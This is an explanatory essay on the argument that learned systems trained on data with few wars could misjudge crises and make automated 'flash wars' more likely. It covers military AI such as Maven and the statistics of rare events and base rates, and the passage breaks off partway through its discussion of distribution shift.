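# Do AI systems make flash wars more likely? The argument that machines trained on rare events will misjudge crises

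## What a flash war is and how the argument runs

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. No known war fits that description. The idea grew out of debates about autonomous weapons in the mid-2010s, and researchers in arms control and AI safety now use it for a broader danger, in which two countries rely on software to detect attacks and to propose or carry out responses. In this scenario, one country's program makes an error, the other's responds to the result, and fighting starts before any leader understands why.

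One argument for expecting such wars is that developers train most AI systems on records of the past, and wars make up a tiny share of those records. A system may therefore perform well on ordinary days but badly as a crisis moves towards war, when a government would most want its help. The usual reply is that machines will not make the decision alone. The argument rests on several claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

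### Where the term comes from

The comparison with stock markets is older than the term "flash war". Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) made it in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for diplomats. They pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped send US share prices down by nearly 10 percent in a very short time. They warned that autonomous systems meeting in a crisis might also behave unexpectedly and cause unintended escalation (a step that makes a conflict more violent or wider).

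A year later, the physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer illustrated that worry with a scenario in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*. Two swarms of armed drones are close together during a severe crisis. Either could destroy the other within seconds, so each side's control software must fire quickly to avoid losing its weapons. Then one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a bug triggers it, and its swarm responds to an attack that never happened. Altmann and Sauer argued that nobody could test or foresee how the two swarms would then interact.

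The term "flash war" appears in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It may be older, since a note to the same passage refers to an April 2016 talk by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst. UNIDIR used the term loosely, without describing a chain of machines reacting to one another. It argued that armed forces with autonomous systems spread across a battlefield would want to shorten the time between decision and action, and that this could be highly destabilising.

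Scharre set out the argument in 2018. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), he observed that stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, whereas war has no referee to call a time-out. He made the same comparison that September in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). But when the Carnegie host asked him to compare cyberspace with the ground, he said a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible". He thought robots might end up shooting at each other, but ships and aircraft take time to move, so people could begin to react. He worried far more about cyberspace, because programs there can exchange thousands of moves before a person notices the first.

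Later writers mostly dropped the caution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives what is now the standard definition, in which several nations automate their defences and an error sets off a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too quick for humans to step in.

### Accidental wars, inadvertent escalation and fast wars

An accidental war begins without any leader deciding to start it, through a malfunction, an unauthorised launch or a false alarm about an attack. Some flash wars would be accidental, but an accidental war can also build over days, with plenty of chances to stop it, and need not involve computers.

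Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect surprises the people who ordered it. For example, a government moves ships to reassure an ally, and its rival thinks it is preparing to attack. History has many examples of governments misunderstanding each other in this way. Before the Gulf War, the United States thought it had deterred Saddam Hussein from seizing Kuwait, while he thought the United States would not respond if he did. Automated systems could make such misreadings more common or leave less time to correct them, and at some point the resulting escalation would count as a flash war.

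A war can also be very fast without being a flash war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses how algorithms could push combat to "machine speed", and it treats escalation as a separate danger, in which automation could reduce the number of steps between an incident and something much worse. The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 moved faster than earlier staffs could have managed, but a government chose to begin it and could have halted it on any day.

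The definition is hardest to apply when people approve every step. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three serving US officers, wrote a fictional case of this kind in *The Machine Beneath*, set on 17 May 2024. At 4:35 a.m. a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship in the South China Sea and sinks it. China has connected its military advisory system directly to logistics, cyber and space networks, so preparations begin without an order. Twelve minutes after the collision, the American advisory system alerts commanders to those preparations. It then assesses that China may be considering a sudden strike and recommends a higher state of readiness. US leaders approve a show of force at 5:15. The Chinese system classes it as the prelude to an American attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders approve at 5:20. By 6:24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

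Neither country in the story has let a machine fire a lethal weapon without human approval. Price and colleagues still call the story a flash war, which stretches the term. In the narrow sense, machines act before anyone has time to approve or refuse. In the broad sense, a person approves, but with so little time or information that the approval adds almost nothing. The argument from rare events mostly relies on the broad sense, because software that detects threats or gives advice does not launch weapons itself.

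The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely a flash war is. It also fits the argument from rare events less well than one might expect, because both advisory systems work roughly as their designers intended. The disaster happens because neither side can tell what the other's system is doing.

### How a learning system is trained

Suppose developers want a program that estimates whether a standoff between two countries will turn violent within a month. They collect past standoffs, describe each one in figures (troop movements, trade, the tone of official statements) and record how it ended. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces an estimate for one case. A training procedure compares the estimate with the actual outcome and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the settings reflect whatever patterns in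 the data helped to predict the outcomes. The developers then test the program on cases withheld from training.

The program's settings contain no theory of why wars start, unless fitting the data happened to produce something like one. Its estimate for a new case depends on how that case resembles the old ones. If only a handful of the old cases ended in war, then few of the adjustments made to the settings during training came from wars.

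The argument from rare events applies only to systems that learn from data, and plenty of military automation does not. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that armed forces have used software to support decisions since the 1970s, and that the early versions ran on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. The Phalanx gun on US warships has an automatic mode in which it fires at any incoming object whose altitude, speed and radar signature meet preset criteria. Such a system can fail badly when events fall outside its rules, but it has no training data, so a shortage of wars in that data cannot be the reason.

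Machines can also learn without past cases. In 2017 Google's AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go against itself, and after only three days it surpassed the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, a world champion, the year before. Price and colleagues gave their fictional advisory systems the same kind of training. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a designer must decide how governments behave in a crisis before a machine can practise one.

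### Four kinds of system

Four kinds of system come up in this debate, and they could contribute to a war in different ways.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts weapons by how much control a person keeps over them. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a supervisor halts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise or halt it in time. By 2015, more than 30 countries operated weapons of the supervised type, nearly all of them to shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles. The Israeli Harpy drone, which is more autonomous, can search an area for up to two and a half hours and attack enemy radars it finds.

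An early-warning system uses sensors and software to detect signs of an attack, such as missile launches. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) treats faulty warnings and autonomous weapons as separate routes to war. Border-patrol robots that fire on one another create a local incident, which leaders may or may not escalate, while a faulty warning of imminent attack goes straight to the leaders who decide whether to go to war.

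Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists several in military use. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data. The paper adds that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development.

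A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including analysis and advice. These models are often part of decision-support systems, so the categories overlap. Language models deserve separate treatment because their training data include a great deal of writing about war, though nobody assembled the data to predict wars.

### What armed forces use now

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to process drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir has been the main contractor since.

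*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how Maven works. The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources onto one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An operator selects one, and the software proposes aircraft or other forces that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can then order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000.

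According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before it existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed and are little help in judging how often Maven was right. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on its performance for Al-Monitor's *AI war* (2026).

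Maven also includes language models, and it used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war. The Pentagon had by then fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and has reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to use their technology on classified networks. A former technology chief for Maven has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draw up courses of action.

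The commitment looks lasting. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for a force built around AI. Two months later, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. He also wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

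Most of this activity is targeting in a war that leaders had already chosen to fight. Finding a missile launcher in a satellite image is a different task from judging whether its owner is about to use it. The public record on Maven is mainly about finding targets, and the remark about adversary intent is the closest it comes to describing such a judgment.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument from rare events to flash wars has six premises.

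1. **States rely on learned systems to judge threats.** The reliance need not be total. It is enough that the output of such systems shapes what leaders believe about an adversary's intentions.

2. **The training data hold few or no wars.** *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) puts the difficulty in terms of where AI has succeeded so far: commercial systems get endless opportunities to train, and war is rare and unpredictable. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), from a US think tank that generally favours military AI, lists scarce and inconsistent data as one of two main obstacles to useful AI predictions about geopolitical events.

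3. **The systems therefore misjudge crises.** A crisis is a period in which leaders see a serious threat, little time to respond and a real chance of fighting. According to IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, from a University of California institute on global conflict, most academic statistical models of conflict take normal peacetime as their basis, when the right comparison for a country in a crisis is with other crises. Training on crises alone would improve the match and shrink the dataset. Jahanbani, James and colleagues, in *Tipping Points*, studied why some near crises become full crises and others do not, and they name the small number of cases as a barrier to answering the question with statistics.

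4. **The misjudgement makes the use of force more likely.** The system reports hostile intent that is absent, or recommends a response that is harsher than the facts justify.

5. **People do not correct the error in time.** They may trust the system too much, lack the means to check it, or have only minutes. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. They may put forces on higher readiness as a precaution while analysts are still working out what the warning means.

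6. **The other side's reaction compounds it.** The rival detects the higher readiness and takes precautions of its own, which the first side's system then registers as further evidence of a threat. ECFR's *Flash Wars*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the fully automated version, where one system reacts to another and causes a third to react.

Premises 2 and 3 are about statistics and would apply equally to a program that forecasts earthquakes. Premise 4 is about the direction of the error, and it does not follow from premise 3. A system trained on very few wars might just as easily miss an enemy's preparations to attack, and that mistake would give nobody a reason to fire first. The last two premises are about how people and institutions would turn one bad estimate into a war that moves too fast for its participants to control.

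The argument depends on all six premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26 percent chance. But the argument concludes only that learned systems make flash wars more likely than they would otherwise be, and even a small increase would matter when nuclear weapons are involved. How likely they would otherwise be is also open to dispute, since the human analysts whom these systems assist have not seen many wars begin either.

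### The reply that machines will not decide alone

The most common objection is that no government intends to hand the decision to a machine. Arab News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. On this view, a learned system is one source of advice among several, and officers and leaders who know the wider situation will discount a poor estimate in a crisis, as Petrov did in 1983.

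This reply challenges premise 5 but not premises 2 and 3. Even if the data is as thin and the system as poor a judge of crises as the argument claims, no war follows so long as somebody catches the mistake. If the reply is correct, better training data would not make premise 5 true either. So the two halves of the debate need different evidence: forecasting records and tests of models for whether the systems misjudge crises, and studies of people working with machines for whether anyone notices.

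Price and colleagues anticipated the reply and rejected it. They argued that people are poor judges of unlikely disasters and that time pressure makes them worse. They compared a leader using a strategic AI to a driver using a map application, who follows the suggested route without knowing how the software chose it, because the route is normally right. If the comparison holds, premise 3 supports premise 5. Users come to trust a system that performs well through years of ordinary days, and they get hardly any practice at spotting the failures that would matter in a crisis.

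The reply also applies better to some of the four kinds of system than to others. A leader can reject a paragraph from a language model or ask a second analyst about a warning. But a ship's crew that has switched its guns to automatic against a salvo of missiles has already given its approval, and can then only try to switch them off.

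## Why systems trained on rare events can understate them

Whether officers would catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on what the mistakes are. Premise 3 is that a system trained on very few wars will misjudge crises. In the simplest version of this premise, the system underestimates the danger because wars are so rare in its data. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, some using data on war, and their results support the premise less than one might expect.

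### High accuracy without a single forecast of war

Suppose that one standoff in 1,000 ends in war. A program that always predicts "no war" would be 99.9 percent accurate but useless, because it would miss every war.

Statisticians call this problem class imbalance. One outcome greatly outnumbers the other, so a program can ignore the rare one and still make few errors. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of a popular remedy, cites a test on mammography data in which a trained program was about 97 percent accurate. Always giving the more common answer would have been 97.68 percent accurate.

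Political scientists ran into the same difficulty. In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, Beck, King and Zeng (2000) used 23,529 yearly records of pairs of countries between 1947 and 1989, keeping only neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Militarized disputes, which involve a threat, display or use of military force and mostly end well short of war, began in 976 of those records, or 4.1 percent. As they pointed out, someone who always predicts no conflict is therefore right 96 percent of the time. They fitted logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It never put the risk of a dispute above 50 percent, the usual threshold for forecasting one, so it never forecast a dispute.

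Neural networks are more flexible models that combine many simple functions, and training adjusts the settings of all these functions together. Lagazio and Russett reported in *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992* that neural networks also lean towards the most common outcome. If 97 percent of the training cases are peaceful, nearly all the adjustments to the network's settings go towards predicting peace correctly.

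One network, trained on 382 disputes and 10,712 peaceful cases from 1946 to 1992, was tested on other cases from the same years. It never forecast a dispute, so it missed all 418 disputes and was right about all 13,451 peaceful cases, for an accuracy of 97 percent. Another network, trained on 564 of each, caught 262 of 318 disputes but also raised 7,229 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 29 was real. Its accuracy was 72 percent, far below the first network's.

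Lagazio and Russett concluded that more data will not remove this bias from a neural network if the extra data are just as lopsided. Their result doesn't quite show that, because the published counts record only which class the network chose for each case. A network that gave every one of the 418 disputes a 40 percent risk would also have classified none of them as disputes, yet for such rare events those would be very good forecasts. A neural network that Beck and colleagues had also trained on lopsided data did better. For 1986 to 1989, years they had kept out of the training data, it gave 14 of the 84 disputes a risk above 50 percent, along with 14 of the 2,398 peaceful cases.

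They attributed the failure of logistic regression more to averaging than to rarity itself. If Swaziland or St. Lucia became slightly less democratic, the risk of war between them would hardly change, but if Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, their risk might drop dramatically. Logistic regression assumes that a factor such as democracy has much the same effect on every pair of countries, so its estimate mostly reflects the thousands of quiet pairs rather than the few dangerous ones.

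Other researchers dispute how much the neural network improved on logistic regression. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* and records it as failed. In that attempt, de Marchi and colleagues (2004) found that neural networks did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Beck and colleagues replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that the network improved on logistic regression by as much as logistic regression improved on a model with no theoretical variables.

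### How logistic regression understates rare events

A model can miss every dispute at a 50 percent cut-off without its probabilities being too low. But King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that the probabilities can also be too low. Their example was a dataset of every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War, in which 1,042 of the 303,814 observations, or 0.34 percent, were of pairs at war.

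In its simplest form, logistic regression makes this estimate:

probability of war = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x might be the number of troops near a border, b is the weight the model gives that number, and a, the intercept, sets the overall level of risk. If b is right but a is too low, every risk estimate will be too low.

King and Zeng explain the bias by lining up all the cases by x, with the calmest on the left and most of the wars towards the right. The many peaceful cases show quite accurately how far to the right peace extends. Five wars give a much poorer idea of how far to the left war extends, because wars could almost certainly occur further left than any of the five. The line that best divides the two groups therefore falls too far to the right, and the model treats some dangerous cases as safe.

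They also derive an approximate size for the error in the intercept. With n cases and an average probability of war p, it is about:

(p − 0.5) / (n · p · (1 − p))

For a rare event the numerator is negative, so the intercept is too low. With 5 wars in 1,000 cases, p is 0.005 and the error is −0.495 divided by 4.975, or about −0.1. The intercept acts on the logarithm of the odds, so this error multiplies the odds of war by e^−0.1, or about 0.9. The model therefore understates the odds by about 10 percent, giving a risk of roughly 0.45 percent instead of 0.50 percent.

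With 500 wars in 100,000 cases, the share of wars is the same. But the error shrinks to −0.495 divided by 497.5, so the model understates the odds by only about 0.1 percent.

| Cases | Wars | Share at war | Odds understated by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 303,814 | 1,042 | 0.34% | 0.05% |

The last row applies the formula to King and Zeng's own data, where the error is almost zero. They call the formula a very rough approximation, meant only as an aid to understanding. It covers a model with one explanatory variable whose effect is already known, which never happens in practice.

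King and Zeng found another source of error, which can be larger. The usual method takes the best estimate of a and b and ignores the uncertainty around it. Suppose the best estimate puts the log-odds of war at −5, which is a probability of 0.67 percent, but −4 and −6 are equally plausible. Those correspond to 1.80 and 0.25 percent, which average 1.02 percent, about 50 percent higher than the best estimate. For events with a probability below 50 percent, averaging over the uncertainty always raises the estimate.

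In simulations, King and Zeng compared ordinary logistic regression with a method that makes both corrections. With 1,000 cases and about 28 events, the largest gap between the two methods' estimates averaged about 2 percentage points. With 20,000 cases and only about 30 events, it was still 1.8 points. They note that a 0.1-point increase in the risk of war across 300,000 pairs would mean about 300 more wars.

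These errors do not make every estimate too low. Logistic regression, fitted in the usual way, makes the average of its estimates over the training data equal the actual share of events, so if some estimates are too low, others must be too high. King and Zeng observe that the error in b therefore tends to run in the opposite direction from the error in a.

### Counting wars instead of measuring their share

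Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, thought that many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from King and Zeng by worrying about a low percentage of events rather than a low number. In his view, 20 events in 1,000 cases is a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be all right, and 2,000 in 100,000 is plenty, although the share of events is 2% each time. Even a dataset of 100,000 cases may produce substantial bias if it has only 20 events.

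Allison's remedy for a small number of events is penalized likelihood, also called the Firth method, which adjusts the fitting procedure to reduce the bias and is close to what King and Zeng proposed. But it cannot supply missing information. Allison answered that "sometimes you just have to give up" when a reader asked how to analyse two events in a sample of 214.

Premise 2, the claim that training data hold few or no wars, therefore supports the argument only if the number of wars is small, not just their share of the record. Adding another million peaceful days would shrink that share but do almost no harm. Although 1,042 looks like enough, it counts pairs of countries, and the number of separate wars is much smaller. If a coalition of 15 states fights a single enemy for a year, the dataset gains 15 observations at war, and the standard method treats them as independent.

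The number of events also has to be large relative to the complexity of the model. Allison cites a common rule of thumb of at least ten events for each quantity the model must estimate. King and Zeng expected the effects to be bigger in models with many such quantities, such as neural networks. There has never been a war in which two nuclear powers fired nuclear weapons at each other.

### A low probability can be correct

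If the data do contain enough wars, whether their rarity still lowers a model's estimates depends on what the training rewards. Systems that produce probabilities are usually trained with a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the estimate matches the true probability.

Logistic regression and many neural networks are trained to minimize a penalty. For each case, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose 1,000 standoffs look identical in the data and one ends in war. A model that gives each a 0.1 percent risk of war has a total penalty of about 7.9. The penalty rises to 14.6 if the model gives each a 1 percent risk, and to 9.3 if it gives each a 0.01 percent risk. If the model gives war zero probability, the one war makes the penalty infinite. The penalty is lowest at the true frequency, so the 999 peaceful cases do not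 pull the estimate below 0.1 percent.

A correct 0.1 percent estimate will look like a failure after the one case in a thousand that ends in war. In a similar example from Beck and colleagues, a model that gives each of 1,000 pairs of countries a 10 percent chance of conflict "predicts" conflict for none of them, yet about 100 should fight. A fair test of a model checks its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

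They checked this by sorting their models' estimates into bands 10 points wide and comparing each band with the actual share of disputes. On the training data, the neural network's estimates matched the outcomes fairly closely. Logistic regression's estimates were reasonable up to about 25 percent but much worse above that. For 1986 to 1989, the network's highest estimates were somewhat too high. So in the cases that would most worry a government, the network tended to exaggerate the danger, even though about 96 percent of its training data consisted of cases of peace.

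Checking a model's forecasts also requires events. If it puts the chance of war at 0.1 percent in ten thousand forecasts, about ten wars should follow, but five or fifteen would be no great surprise. A developer who counts five cannot tell whether the model overstated the risk by a factor of two or the period was lucky. The estimates may be good, but there are too few wars to find out. This seems a stronger objection to relying on such a system than the claim that rarity biases it.

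### The threshold for acting

Somebody has to decide how high a probability must be before the system raises an alarm or a commander acts. That threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed crisis would do.

M is the harm from failing to act before a real attack, and F is the harm from acting on a false alarm. If the probability of attack is p, the expected harm from doing nothing is p × M and the expected harm from acting is (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). The familiar 50 percent threshold is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful.

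How likely an attack must be to justify a response depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack. If missing an attack would be 99 times as bad as waking a team of analysts for nothing, they should be woken when the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. Someone who thinks that launching missiles on a false alarm would be 999 times as bad as holding fire under a real attack should want 99.9 percent certainty before launching. An estimate of 2 percent would therefore be high enough to wake the analysts but far too low to justify a launch.

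Beck and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the threshold should change when one kind of error is worse than the other, but they kept 50 percent because almost everyone in their field used it. Kennedy (2015), in *Making useful conflict predictions*, distinguishes the problems that rare events can cause in estimating a model from those they can cause in choosing the threshold for a warning. The distinction matters for premise 3 because a bad threshold is easily mistaken for a bad model. A system with accurate probabilities and a 50 percent threshold would give no warning before nearly every war, but its developers could quickly fix that by lowering the threshold, without any new data.

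### Rebalancing the data

Developers often change the mix of cases that the model trains on. They can oversample, which means repeating the wars until they are as numerous as the peaceful cases, or undersample, which means discarding most of the peaceful cases. They can also add invented wars to the training data.

The best-known way to invent examples of a rare event is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, 2002). It takes one real example, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other rare examples, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them. Applied to conflict data, it might produce a war whose values for distance, trade and military strength fall halfway between those of two real wars, even though such a war may not be possible.

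By November 2026, more than 34,000 works had cited the SMOTE paper. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79 percent of the decided comparisons in the papers that proposed them. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when the comparison uses a strong model and a well-chosen threshold. The review also estimates that 37 percent of applications rebalance the whole dataset before setting aside cases for testing, which leaks information from the test cases into training and inflates the reported results.

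Rebalancing also tends to make a model's probabilities less accurate. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict medical risks, advises against rebalancing routinely when doctors need accurate probabilities, because the model learns from an artificial rate of events. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on five public datasets. The gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Both methods improved a score that researchers commonly use to judge performance on the rare class, so anyone checking only that score would have missed the wider gap.

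The worst result came from a dataset with 34 rare examples among 2,417, where undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 cases, because a control experiment with another set of that size gave nearly the same result. But the control set was also half rare and half common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having few cases from the effect of an artificial balance.

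Weighting changes how much each case counts without changing the data. A developer can penalize errors on wars more heavily than errors on peaceful cases. In Liu's tests, weighting barely affected calibration, with a gap of 0.058. Intharah and colleagues recommend weighting with a well-chosen threshold as the baseline that any new method should have to beat.

King and Zeng use weights for the opposite purpose, to restore the true proportions of war and peace after sampling. Collecting every war but only a small sample of peaceful cases can save researchers up to 99 percent of the cost of gathering data. They can spend the savings on things that are hard to measure, such as how leaders saw the situation. If half the sample is war and the real rate is 1 in 1,000, each war gets a weight of 0.002 and each peaceful case a weight of 1.998.

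### When rebalanced models overstate the danger

If nobody corrects for the altered proportions of war and peace in the training data, the model will greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose developers train it on equal numbers of war and peace cases, and it gives a new standoff a 50 percent chance of war. Nothing in the case points either way, so the estimate is just the share of wars in the training data. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate should be 0.1 percent.

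King and Zeng's prior correction makes this adjustment for any estimate. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds of war ÷ odds of war in the training data)

Here the true odds are 1 to 999 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the correction divides the odds of every estimate by 999. An estimate of 50 percent becomes 0.1 percent, 90 percent becomes 0.9 percent, and 99 percent becomes about 9 percent. For logistic regression, subtracting a constant from the intercept gives the same result, and King and Zeng show that this also works for neural networks with a logistic output.

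The US government has already made this mistake. In 1994, at Vice President Al Gore's request, it set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics consulting for the CIA, to forecast where governments would collapse. They collected every past failure but only a sample of countries that had not failed, and did not correct for this imbalance. According to King's *State Failure* (2005), they reported a 72 percent chance of failure for Brazil when their own model, read correctly, implied 11 percent, and 45 percent for Somalia instead of 4 percent. Both corrections divide the odds by about 20, as one would expect if a single constant had been left out. King and Zeng's *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001) nevertheless called the group's data the best in existence and noted that the corrections were easy to make.

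Liu found that prior correction fails after rebalancing with SMOTE, because the invented examples change what the rare events look like as well as how many there are. Developers can instead recalibrate the model against real cases held back from training. In Liu's tests this cut the gap for SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, which was smaller than the gap with no rebalancing. But it leaves less data for training, a serious loss when there are only a few dozen wars.

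Lagazio and Russett tried a less direct fix. They trained their network on equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases but stopped training when it did best on a separate set with realistic proportions. They preferred this to prior correction, which they feared could magnify errors in the network's settings. The network still flagged 28 percent of the test cases as disputes, though just over 1 percent actually were.

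According to premise 4, misjudgement makes the use of force more likely. This is most plausible if the system exaggerates threats. A shortage of wars in the data usually makes a system understate the risk of war, though only slightly once the data include a few hundred wars. Developers who know about the shortage and overcorrect for it can cause a much larger error, making the system exaggerate the risk. They can avoid this with one line of arithmetic, but only if they know the true rate of war. King and Zeng thought that rate was easy to find, because anyone can count the wars and the pairs of countries. But this count gives the rate across all pairs in an ordinary year, which is the wrong rate for two countries whose forces are already on alert.

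## Training on peacetime, use in a crisis

Two countries on alert differ from an ordinary pair in more than the base rate. Familiar signs can change their meaning. A call-up of reservists is routine during an annual exercise but not a week after an ultimatum. A system may also receive readings unlike anything in its training data, because armed forces keep some radar modes secret until a war starts.

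Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which people use it. It gives premise 3 a stronger form than rarity does. Errors caused by rarity mostly shrink as examples accumulate, but a shift can leave a system with no relevant examples, and more years of peacetime data would not supply any.

### No training set for nuclear war

Paul Scharre made this argument in January 2025, in a debate at CSIS about whether the United States should use AI in nuclear command and control. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he asked what data anyone would train such a system on, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In his view, AI systems are "effectively blind" when a situation falls outside their training data, so one should expect them to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. He was especially worried about a warning system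 that gave accurate results throughout peacetime and went wrong only in a crisis, after its users had learned to trust it. He added that self-driving cars have driven into concrete barriers and fire trucks even though they have abundant data.

His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, was more concerned about time. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in half an hour at most, and every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the president one less to decide. She wanted AI to speed up tasks such as classifying objects and calculating flight paths. Neither speaker wanted AI to decide whether to launch.

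They disagree partly because they are discussing different tasks. Countries test missiles regularly, so there are real data on what a launch looks like, and a missile obeys the same laws of motion in war as in peace. There are no comparable data on whether a frightened government is about to fire. Scharre's objection is much stronger for judgements of intent than for the calculations Mineiro had in mind.

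In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. Data on nuclear crises are so scarce that developers would have to train a system on other crises, which would make it more likely to miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one. Nuclear crises also depend on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, so even good data on one may be of little use in interpreting the next. Messmer still thinks AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time.

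People have no experience of nuclear war to learn from either. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack when he dismissed the Soviet warning of 1983. Messmer recounts that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and knew that the warning system was new. He reached the right answer using general knowledge about wars and machines. Premise 3 therefore depends on how well a learned system can apply what it has learned to conditions it has never met. Scharre argued that it cannot do this, but the evidence from other fields is more mixed.

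### How often crises end in war

The simplest kind of shift is a change in the base rate. Adi Rao, a researcher at IGCC, gives figures from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since the end of the First World War. The database defines a crisis as premise 3 does. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have passed without violence, a third have led to minor clashes, another quarter to serious clashes, and the other 17 percent to full-scale war.

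| Crises since 1945 | Share that reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilization | 19% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw a less serious threat | 37% |

The 61 percent figure is not very surprising, because those crises were already violent when they began. The figure for military moves is more useful. Crises that began with a mobilization or a show of force were no more likely to escalate than those that began with words or sanctions, so a system would be wrong to treat troop movements as the most alarming way for a crisis to begin.

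Suppose that in a typical year one pair of countries in 5,000 goes to war. (King and Zeng's figure of 0.34 percent is higher partly because it counts every year of each war and every pair of countries in it.) An analyst then learns that troops are massing on a border, and this evidence is 20 times likelier before a war than otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by 20:

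new odds of war = starting odds × 20

If the starting probability is 1 in 5,000, the evidence raises the odds from 1:4,999 to 20:4,999, a probability of 0.4 percent. If it is 17 percent, the share of crises that reach full-scale war, the same evidence raises the odds from 17:83 to 340:83, a probability of about 80 percent. A system trained on data from ordinary years could therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still report a negligible risk.

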